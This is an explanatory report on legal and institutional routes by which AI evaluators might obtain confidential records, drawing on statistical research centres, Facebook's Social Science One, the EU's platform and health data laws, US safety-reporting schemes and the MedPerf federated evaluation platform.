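Government statistical agencies have let outsiders analyse confidential records for decades. Many organise access around the Five Safes, a set of questions that staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s. Tanvi Desai, Felix Ritchie and Richard Welpton described the approach in *Five Safes* (2016). The right-hand column below applies the questions to an invented test of a chatbot that advises people on disability benefits.

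| | Question | In the chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The test looks for eligible people whom the chatbot turns away |
| Safe people | Can the agency trust the users to follow the rules? | Named testers complete training and sign an agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | The model runs on a computer with no internet connection |
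| Safe data | How much could the records reveal about someone? | Staff remove names and any fields the test doesn't need |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Staff inspect the scores before release |

An agency judges the five together, so strict controls in one place can make up for weaker ones elsewhere. If the computer is locked down and staff check every result, the agency can leave more detail in the records. This helps AI evaluators, who often need the unusual details that de-identification removes. But a secure computer can't make up for a project that people consider improper, as the dispute over Foresight showed.

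In the United States, the Census Bureau runs more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers with universities and other partners. Seven federal agencies provide data directly through them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*. A researcher first proposes a project to the agency that holds the data, and approval takes months, according to the Miami Herald's *How federal confidential data contribute to the 'public good'*. A researcher who wants census data must also pass a background check and swear to keep the data confidential for life. Breaking that oath can lead to up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

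Researchers at secure data centres traditionally work in a locked room, at a terminal that displays the data but stores nothing. Staff check all results for information about individual people or firms before releasing them. For example, they would block a table showing the combined revenue of the two steelmakers in a county, even if it named neither company, because each could subtract its own revenue from the total to learn the other's.

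Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK), a publicly funded partnership, specialises in linking records held by different parts of government, such as school results and criminal convictions. In a typical arrangement, each department sends names and dates of birth, but not the results or convictions, to a separate linking team. The team works out which entries belong to the same person and gives each person a code. Researchers then analyse the school results and convictions in a secure research environment, where the records carry these codes instead of names.

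An AI evaluator could use the same method to find out what happened to people after a decision. A benefits agency's records of past claims might not show whether someone it turned away later ended up in hospital, but linked health records could. Much of ADR UK's work relies on a power in the Digital Economy Act 2017 that allows public bodies to share de-identified data with accredited researchers but does not oblige them to, so a nervous department can still refuse.

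### What happened when new centres opened

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) examines how the American centres affected economists. The centres opened in different cities at different times, so the researchers could compare economists who had gained a centre nearby with those who had not, before and after each opening.

New secure data centres increased the use of confidential data and helped applied economists publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Some of the gain came from economists who didn't use the data themselves but took up topics related to their neighbours' findings and borrowed their methods.

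A later analysis by Nagaraj and colleagues (2025) suggests how valuable the data are to researchers who get them. Papers based on confidential data were 50% more likely than the same researchers' other papers to appear in economics' top five journals, and they received 28% more citations. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of opening a centre. It removes differences in talent between researchers, but economists may save their best ideas for data that take months to get. The users were mostly established researchers at prestigious universities.

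The openings were not random either. Randy Walsh, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, campaigned for eight years before the city got its centre, according to the Miami Herald. Universities with energetic economists are more likely to campaign for a centre, and their research might have improved anyway. But after such a long wait, the exact year of opening is partly luck, which makes a before-and-after comparison more convincing.

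Nagaraj and Tranchero measured researchers' use of data much more directly than agencies' willingness to share it. The agencies had already agreed to give approved researchers access, and a new centre mainly saved those researchers a trip to another city. The result still shows that inconvenience alone can leave available data unused. A hospital that let AI evaluators use its records only on site might conclude that nobody wanted them, when the obstacle was the journey.

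Agencies can also reduce paperwork. American agencies now accept applications for confidential data through a shared process, which was in its third year according to the NCSES's *SAP Annual Report 2025*. Hospitals have no similar process for AI evaluators, who may need to learn a new procedure at every site.

### Facebook's promise to researchers

Statistical agencies exist partly to provide information, but technology firms don't. The best-known attempt to get a firm to share data voluntarily went badly. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The next month, Facebook agreed to give independent researchers data on its role in elections and democracy. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to manage access.

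King and Persily wanted to protect both Facebook's secrets and the researchers' independence. A small group of senior academics would learn in confidence what data the company had and help decide what to offer. Other researchers would then apply to use the data. Charitable foundations would pay for their work, and Facebook would have no right to approve the findings before publication.

King and Persily expected the first big release to take two months, but it took 20. Facebook worried that giving out detailed data would breach the GDPR and its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Many academics thought the GDPR left enough room for research. In August 2019, with the chosen researchers still waiting for data, the foundations gave Facebook until the end of September to deliver it.

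The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, gave little weight to the legal argument. In January 2020 it suggested that companies were reluctant to admit researchers less because of data protection than because they had no business reason to make the effort. Facebook did have some reason to worry, though, because Cambridge Analytica had got its data through an academic, and Facebook lost trust and was fined $5 billion as a result.

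Facebook finally released the data in February 2020. The data covered about 38 million web links and included the number of people who had viewed, shared or reacted to each one, broken down by features such as country and age group. To protect users, Facebook applied differential privacy, which added random noise to these numbers.

The noise affects rare events much more than common ones. If it typically shifts a count by 2,000 (an invented figure), a link with a million views is hardly affected, but a link with 500 views might appear to have −1,500 or 2,500. Ordinary statistical methods can also give biased answers on noisy data, and Georgina Evans and King developed corrections for that bias. But no correction can recover what happened to one obscure link, so a researcher studying a rumour in a small community would have learned little.

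A worse problem, unrelated to privacy, was that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings Facebook could not infer. Facebook told researchers this in September 2021, after they had been using the data for 19 months. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the numbers didn't match a report on popular content that Facebook had published the month before. Facebook apologised and called the omission a technical error.

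The researchers couldn't have found the mistake by checking their own work, because they had no access to the original logs or to the program that turned the logs into counts, and they couldn't compare the counts with individual accounts. Rerunning their code on the same faulty data, as the American Economic Association's kind of check does, would have reproduced the error. Giglietto found the mistake only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

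The same thing could easily happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose a hospital's software extracts only cases with a final diagnosis code, and patients who die soon after arrival often don't get one. A triage chatbot tested on the remaining patients would look safer than it is. An evaluator could guard against this by comparing the dataset with a total from another source, such as the number of deaths the hospital reported to the government.

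Platforms can also end voluntary access. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, the following year. In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers to the social media data they need to study online harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

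### Europe's legal duty to share

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. The requirement applies to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month.

Researchers can ask the company directly for data that are already public, such as posts anyone can see. For private data, such as a platform's records of the posts users have reported, they need approval as "vetted researchers". That route opened in October 2025 and works as follows:

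1. The researcher applies through an online portal, naming the service, the data and the risk to be studied. Each service needs a separate application.
2. The application goes to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for most large platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher can also apply through the regulator at home, which gives a non-binding opinion.
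3. The regulator checks the applicant against conditions that Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* sets out. For example, the applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is paying. The researcher must also justify the data requested and show how the team will protect them.
4. If satisfied, the regulator sends the company a formal request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.
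5. The regulator decides how the researcher gets access. The company can suggest a method, but the rules published on EUR-Lex say that the suggestion is not binding.

Facebook controlled what data it released through Social Science One and when. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can overrule a company that would prefer to give researchers nothing.

The new gatekeepers have been strict, however. On the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data to study how paid political content may have affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator turned them down in February 2026 (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

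Goanta and Iamnitchi's application failed on five of seven criteria. For example, the regulator was not satisfied that they would keep the data secure or that they needed all the data and time periods they had requested. They also failed to prove that they were university researchers, because their supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had helped test the procedure before it opened, so inexperience explains little of the failure. They had prepared the application as they would a grant proposal, and now think a university should treat such an application as a legal filing and involve its lawyers and security staff from the start.

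Regulators had received 49 data access applications from researchers by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had approved none, according to a September conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Regulators often go through several rounds of questions with an applicant, so some of these requests may yet succeed. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had predicted a slow start because researchers, regulators and platforms were likely to have different expectations.

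As of that September talk, the vetted route had delivered no private data, and the delay came from the regulators. It was too early to know whether companies would obey a formal request, or how good the data they sent would be.

Requests for public data have a longer record. According to Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of them, while TikTok approved about three quarters. But approval doesn't guarantee good data. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, while Goanta and Iamnitchi describe its research tool as incomplete and full of bugs. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the Act in conflict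 with the GDPR, much as Facebook had argued years earlier.

Companies can also read the duty narrowly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes platforms refusing requests by saying the research wasn't exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. A university study comparing European and American users might fail that test.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first such penalty under the Act. Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the fine covered three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. X's terms banned researchers from collecting this data independently, and its official procedure put further obstacles in their way.

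X had 90 working days to fix its treatment of researchers. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for doing so, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so reaching an agreed plan took more than two and a half years, long enough that a doctoral student who needed the data at the start might have graduated. The shopping site AliExpress avoided a fine on researcher access by making binding commitments, which may be a quicker way to settle such disputes.

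In August 2026 the Commission extended the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because the chatbot can search the web and the Act has no category for AI models. Companies normally get four months to comply after such a decision. Given how long regulators have taken with other applications, a researcher who applied in December 2026 would be unlikely to see any private ChatGPT data before the spring of 2027.

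University researchers can now ask a regulator to order access to records of ChatGPT conversations, even if OpenAI would rather keep them private. The applicant would have to tie the request to a systemic risk in Europe, such as harm to users' mental health, and commercial AI auditors would not qualify. OpenAI might argue that the rules don't cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

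## Laws that protect those who share and laws that compel sharing

The EU's rules for platforms compel companies to share data, but lawmakers have more often chosen to protect organisations that share voluntarily. The United States has offered such protection to hospitals that report mistakes, companies that warn each other about hackers, and pilots who admit errors. None of these schemes was designed for AI testing. Each applied to the whole country, so there is no unprotected group for comparison, and their records can only suggest what effect legal protection has.

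### Hospitals that report their own mistakes

A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) is an often private body that collects reports of medical errors from hospitals and advises them on how to prevent more. Congress created the scheme in 2005 because hospitals feared that anything they wrote about a mistake would be used against them. If a hospital prepares information for a PSO and sends it, it becomes privileged, so courts generally can't demand it. PSOs may then pass reports to a national database, after a contractor has removed anything that identifies the people or hospitals involved.

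The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has reviewed the scheme twice. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of hospitals, of which 474 replied. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) relied on a survey of patient safety organizations (PSOs) and a few interviews, including four with hospitals.

| | 2019 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals working with a PSO | 59% | "Over half", from the 2019 survey |
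| Doubt about legal protection | A challenge for 27% of participating hospitals | Persists, according to interviews |
| PSOs using the national database's format | 43 of 74 | 23 of the 44 that work with hospitals |
| PSOs that sent data to the database | 18 since it began | 3 of those 44 in 2022 |
| Reports in the database | 1.8 million in total | 200,110 received in 2022 |

The last two rows compare running totals with a single year, so they don't show a collapse in reporting. But 200,110 reports is very few for a national system, given that one PSO told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

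Legal protection probably helped to recruit hospitals. In the 2019 survey, 83% of participating hospitals called it a very important reason for joining, though even more (94%) said the same about improving safety. Nearly all of them found the arrangement valuable, and 80% said that a PSO's feedback had helped to prevent further harm. These answers are self-reported, and hospitals that volunteer may already care more about safety than the rest.

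Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that stayed out said that doubt about the protection was a factor. They had some reason for doubt, since Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the privilege did not cover error reports required by state law, and Florida's reached a similar conclusion in 2017. One PSO said that some Florida hospitals had stopped reporting because of the uncertainty. But hospitals could give several reasons for staying out, and 97% said that the scheme duplicated other safety work and 87% mentioned the workload, problems that even complete legal protection would not have solved.

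Few reports reached the national database even when hospitals had already shared them with a PSO. The database accepts only one format, which many PSOs don't use, but this can't be the whole explanation, because about 20 of the PSOs working with hospitals used the format and still sent nothing. (The count of PSOs using the format is from 2023 and the count of senders is from 2022, but the difference between the counts is too large for the mismatch in years to matter much.) According to HHS OIG, PSOs got little of value back from the database, and hospitals feared that the health department would punish them for what it learned. They feared this even though the department can't see who submitted a report. The agency in charge of the database later acted on HHS OIG's recommendation to explain the database's security and limits on use more clearly, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation in March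 2026.

Privileged reports also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. HHS OIG found that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. An AI evaluator with access to the original charts might therefore find failures that were never reported to a PSO.

The scheme would only partly protect an AI evaluation. In 2016 the health department said that information prepared for any purpose other than reporting to a PSO is not privileged. If a hospital drew up a list of correct diagnoses for an AI evaluator, and so recorded its own mistakes, a court could therefore be entitled to see the list. However, the 2005 law allows disclosure of privileged material to research and evaluation projects that the health secretary has approved, so an approved evaluator might be able to use error reports that a PSO already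 holds.

### Does privilege hide negligence?

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. The hospital investigates, finds that two similar overdoses happened that year because of a confusing label, and sends its analysis to a patient safety organization (PSO). The patient's family sues, but their lawyer can't get the analysis.

Patients' advocates object to this. Experts at one safety group told HHS OIG that hospitals may be using the privilege to withhold information, for instance by reporting an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the family. HHS OIG did not establish whether hospitals do this.

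Defenders can reply that the law leaves original records unprotected. A court can still see the patient's chart, bill and discharge papers, and a hospital can't make a chart secret by sending a copy to a PSO. In the example, the lawyer could still prove the overdose from the chart. Kentucky's Supreme Court also held in 2016 that storing information in a protected system doesn't excuse a hospital from reporting what other laws require.

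That reply is correct about the overdose but doesn't help with the label. One patient's chart doesn't mention the other two patients, and the pattern across all three is the best evidence that the hospital was careless. But without the privilege, the hospital might never have written the analysis. Then the lawyer would be no better off, and the label might still be in use. So the strength of the objection depends on how many of these analyses exist only because they are privileged, which neither report measured.

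A law could keep an AI evaluation's list of correct answers out of court but require the hospital to tell any patient the list shows it harmed. The US health department already offers hospitals a procedure for telling patients about errors, but four of the five patient safety organizations that its inspector general interviewed had not made it part of their work.

### Companies that warn each other about hackers

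The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious website. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), the act shields companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over what they share and from antitrust liability for cooperating with rivals. The shared information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

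In 2016 the government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that passes warning signs of cyber threats, or indicators, from computer to computer. The figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators shared (millions) |
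|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 |

The act was in force throughout these years, so it can't be the reason for the 65% fall in outside participants after 2020 or for the swings in volume, which came mostly from single contributors. One federal body that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied more than eight million that year. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. DHS OIG also criticised the agency that runs the exchange for doing too little to recruit members.

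The act also protects other channels, so the exchange's decline doesn't prove that companies shared less overall. Many companies prefer to share through industry groups. The best-known group, for financial firms, had 7,000 members by October 2017 (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*). It predates the act, and much of its success comes from ties between its members. Banks compete, but they also trade with each other and lose money if a partner's systems fail, and many of their security staff already knew each other.

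Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and concluded that the act had done little to improve sharing. Companies had told Congress that they were afraid of being sued, and Congress believed them. The act did much less to ensure that companies trusted the recipient, got something in return, or received usable information than it did to address that fear. Some interviewees were reluctant to share with any government agency, regardless of the formal rules, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

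Some companies also continued to fear legal trouble despite the act's protection. Seven inspectors general reviewed the act in the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The Justice Department's inspector general reported that some companies still worried that sharing could raise antitrust problems, even though the act explicitly addresses antitrust. Some also thought that cooperating with law enforcement could hurt their business or get them into trouble with regulators. Other departments complained that many indicators arrived without enough context to show whether they were still relevant.

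### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress limited the act to ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Its expiry should have been a good test of how much the protection encouraged sharing. A congressional staffer quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) predicted that information sharing would fall by perhaps 80 to 90%.

Nothing on that scale seems to have happened, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported two weeks into the lapse that companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing, because they feared the consequences of revealing their own flaws. Some large security firms promised to keep sharing as before. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) concluded that sharing had slowed but not collapsed. It cited the security chief of a health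 industry group, who had seen less willingness to share with the government.

None of these accounts includes a count of indicators before and during the lapse. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because the federal government shut down the day after the act expired, which could have slowed sharing by itself. Companies also had reason to expect Congress to restore the protection soon, and a bill introduced in October would have covered the gap retroactively. A company may take a risk for six weeks that it would not accept permanently. The lapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the protection disappeared for good.

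Congress has since renewed the act only for short periods. The first renewal ran from 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026, and after a second lapse of several days, Congress extended the act to 30 September 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would extend the act by ten years, but the Senate's version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

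The dispute is mostly about government contact with social media companies, not information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants the renewal to limit that contact. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have deterred organisations that had not yet started sharing. That would matter for AI testing because almost every hospital would be new to it.

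### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had a reason not to use it, because the FAA could suspend their licences.

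The solution was to have NASA receive the reports instead, which it has done since April 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA knows about aviation but can't punish pilots, and it removes names before passing on what it learns. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party and invites reports from controllers, cabin crew and mechanics as well as pilots.

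The legal protection has two parts. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the person who sent it, except in cases of accidents or crimes, according to the regulation quoted in NASA (2021). Second, if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will waive the fine or suspension. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown a lack of competence.

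The waiver is unusual because it leaves pilots better off for reporting. A pilot who drifts into restricted airspace and doesn't report it may have their licence suspended, whereas one who reports it probably won't. *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the private pilots' association AOPA, says that pilots often file for this reason. A hospital that reports to a PSO gets no similar benefit, because the privilege only stops the report itself from making the hospital's position worse.

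The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training website. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but pilots got immunity and NASA's neutrality together, so the total doesn't show how much each contributed. Reporting is also easy for pilots, who describe what happened in a short form and have no patient records to prepare or committee to consult. And because people choose what to report, the total is a poor guide to how common any mistake is, information that safety evaluations often need.

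### Too weak, too uncertain or aimed at the wrong obstacle

Little evidence suggests that the American protections failed because they were too weak, and broader immunity would not have made the cyber threat indicators more useful. The 2015 cybersecurity act protects organizations that share them against lawsuits, antitrust liability and public disclosure, but the exchange it supports had only 87 participants outside the federal government in 2024.

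Uncertainty is a better explanation for hospitals. The PSO privilege appears strong as written, but a hospital lawyer in Florida can't be sure what it covers. When the cybersecurity act lapsed, lawyers seem mostly to have slowed sharing rather than stopped it, which suggests that uncertainty hinders sharing but perhaps isn't enough to stop organisations that already share.

The evidence best fits the idea that the laws addressed the wrong obstacle, or only one of several. Hospitals outside the PSO scheme complained about duplicated work more often than about legal doubt, and the PSOs had little to gain from the national database. Aviation rewarded the people who reported and kept the regulator out of the reporting process, which addressed two problems the other schemes left open. The health department also used a contractor as an intermediary with hospitals, but the contractor works for the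 department, and hospitals remain suspicious. AI evaluators who want hospitals to reveal mistakes may do better to work through a body that has no power over hospitals and isn't paid by one that does.

### America's ban on blocking health records

Lawmakers can also penalise refusal to share data. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban applies to hospitals and other healthcare providers, makers of certified health records software, and networks that move records between organisations.

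The ban took effect in April 2021. Software companies and networks have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation since September 2023, and since July 2024 a hospital that breaks the ban can lose three-quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare payment rates. The government estimated a median loss of about $394,000 per hospital, with a range from about $30,000 to $2.4 million. For many hospitals, the loss would be far more than the cost of preparing records for a test. However, the health department had not publicly penalised anyone by September 2025, when it announced a crackdown.

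The ban is mainly useful for patient care. If a patient moves to a new city, the old hospital can't withhold the records from the new doctor just to discourage patients from leaving. An outside AI evaluator has a much weaker claim. The ban does not cover de-identified records, because the legal definition of electronic health information excludes them. It can cover identifiable records, but a hospital may refuse to release these until the applicant meets the requirements of privacy law, such as getting each patient's authorisation. A provider also violates the ban only if it knows its conduct is unreasonable.

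The ban could still help an evaluator indirectly, because it strengthens patients' right to their records. Patients could download their charts through an app and donate them for a test, much as clinics gave Robert Nussbaum copies of Myriad's reports. The hospital could not veto the donations, but the volunteers might not be typical of its patients.

### Finland's permit authority

Finland has gone further than most countries in making health records available for purposes other than care. A 2019 law set up Findata, a public authority that began work in 2020. Researchers who need records from several public bodies, or from private clinics, apply to Findata for a single permit instead of negotiating with each hospital. If Findata grants the permit, the organisations holding the records must supply them. Findata then combines the records, replaces names with codes and provides access in a secure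 research environment.

This removes the holder's power to refuse, but the researcher still has to wait and pay. The law gives Findata three months to decide on a complete application, which it can extend by another three, and then 60 working days to deliver the data. If Findata used all of this time, the researcher would wait about nine months. In its early years, Findata had a backlog and often missed its deadlines.

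When it opened, Findata charged applicants from the European Economic Area €1,000 for a decision and €115 an hour for preparing the data. If preparation took 60 hours, the bill would have been €7,900, excluding the fees that hospitals and registers charge for extracting their records and the rent for a secure environment. Since May 2022, researchers have had to analyse the data in an environment that meets Findata's security requirements, and many complained that this made projects more expensive and international work harder.

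Under the law, the data that AI evaluators can get also depends on their purpose. Findata can release individual patients' records for scientific research, but it generally provides only aggregate statistics for "development and innovation". A university that wants to publish a study of a chatbot's mistakes is therefore likely to get more detailed data than a company that wants to check its product before launch, even if they run the same test.

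It is hard to say how much the compulsion itself achieved. Finland already had excellent national registers and a long tradition of research on them, so many of Findata's applicants would probably have got data under the old system too.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space will extend a similar system to the whole EU. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data will apply from March 2029. It lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, as a permitted purpose within health research, so an evaluator won't have to argue that a safety test counts as some other kind of research.

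Each country will have at least one health data access body. An evaluator will apply to it for a permit, and if the body agrees, the hospital or company holding the records must provide them. Companies can apply as well as universities, unlike under the platform rules. The main terms are:

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dates | Most health data from 26 March 2029; some kinds, including genetic and clinical trial data, from 26 March 2031 |
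| Waiting time | Three months for a decision, with a possible extension of three; holders normally have up to three months to supply the data |
| Fees | Must reflect costs and can include the holder's cost of preparing data; countries may offer discounts to groups such as university researchers |
| Trade secrets | The holder identifies them and the access body decides how to protect them; it must refuse access if the protection would not be good enough |
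| Opt-outs | Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason; countries may allow limited exceptions for important public purposes |
| Penalties for holders | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to supply data |
| Penalties for users | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious misuse, such as identifying patients |

These terms address several obstacles that hospital managers describe. A hospital can recover the cost of preparing records, and it can't cite potentially embarrassing results as a reason to turn down an evaluator. The evaluator must publish the results within 18 months. The law also takes the decision away from the hospital's lawyers, who might otherwise be blamed for saying yes.

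Trade secrets could become the main point of dispute. Facebook and TikTok used legal objections to limit what researchers received, and a medical software company could claim that its logs reveal how its product works. Unlike them, the company will have to persuade a public authority. How often it succeeds will depend on the national bodies, which could be as slow and strict as Europe's platform regulators.

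Opt-outs can make a test less representative, but the effect may be small. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 10% of all patients, and 5% of patients opt out. Even if the chatbot gives dangerous advice to 30% of those who opted out, a test on the rest would show a rate of 8.9%. The distortion would be much worse if many people in a particular group, such as those with HIV, opted out and the evaluator wanted to know how the chatbot treated that group.

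The regulation leaves some practical problems to the evaluator. Access bodies will provide records, but someone still has to work out the correct answers. Evaluators will have to work in a secure environment and may take out only results that don't contain personal data, so a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers could not receive the records. The system also covers only health data, so it will not help anyone who wants a bank's loan applications or a benefits office's old claims.

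### Sensitive data and bias testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with the narrower problem that privacy law can make it hard for companies to check for discrimination. To find out whether a hiring tool treats disabled applicants unfairly, for example, a tester needs to know which applicants are disabled, but the GDPR restricts the use of data on matters such as disability, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

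The act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, extended this permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. It kept the requirement of strict necessity. The main conditions are:

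- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes, and records who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It keeps a record of why it needed the data.

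The provision permits testing but doesn't oblige anyone to supply data for it. A bank can use ethnicity data it lawfully holds to check its own loan model, but a developer can't use the provision to demand that data from the bank. The ban on passing data to other parties also makes the provision a poor basis for an independent audit, although an evaluator working under contract and under the bank's control may be less restricted. The provision covers only bias, so a hospital measuring how often a chatbot misses heart attacks would need another legal basis, such as the GDPR's exception for scientific research.

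## Pilots that test AI models without handing over the data

Clinical trial platforms and the European Health Data Space don't solve the problem that most commercial chatbots run on their developers' servers, where patients' records can't be sent. Running the chatbot in the hospital or in a secure research environment would keep the records in place, but the developer would have to hand over a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

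Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar conflict between developers, who want to protect their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), and evaluators, who want to hide the test questions so that developers can't train on them. For example, the testers who ran OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements seldom protect evaluators' secrets. Testing a model on patients' records is harder still, because the hospital may want to keep the records from both the developer and the evaluator.

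### How MedPerf works

MedPerf is a free platform for federated evaluation, which sends the model to each data holder. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that brings companies and universities together to build AI benchmarks. As Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, a test has five main steps:

1. A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, decides what to test, which patients to include and how to score the answers. It also supplies the software for preparing data and calculating scores.
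2. Developers register their models, packaged so that they run the same way on different computers. The committee approves each model that passes a compatibility check.
3. A hospital that wants to take part prepares its records, adds the correct answers and registers the dataset. The central server receives summary statistics, if the hospital agrees, but no records.
4. The hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. It can disconnect them from the internet during the run, so that the model can't send records anywhere.
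5. The scoring software compares the model's answers with the correct ones. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them.

The last step lets the hospital veto publication after it has seen the result. This may reassure managers, but it can distort the findings. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at eight hospitals and 60% of the time at two others of the same size. Its average is 84%, but if the two hospitals with low scores keep them private, everyone else will see 90%. An organiser could ask hospitals to commit to publication before the run, or at least publish the number of runs that produced no public score.

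MedPerf could also shorten negotiations. Karargyris and colleagues say hospitals often need several months to agree a contract for sharing data, and they hope MedPerf's built-in safeguards will make a standard contract possible. But someone at the hospital still has to prepare and label the records.

### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

MedPerf's biggest early trial was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition for software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models and 32 institutions on six continents. Five of the models were new entries and 36 came from an earlier competition. Testing at 24 additional institutions more than quadrupled the number of test cases available from the earlier competition.

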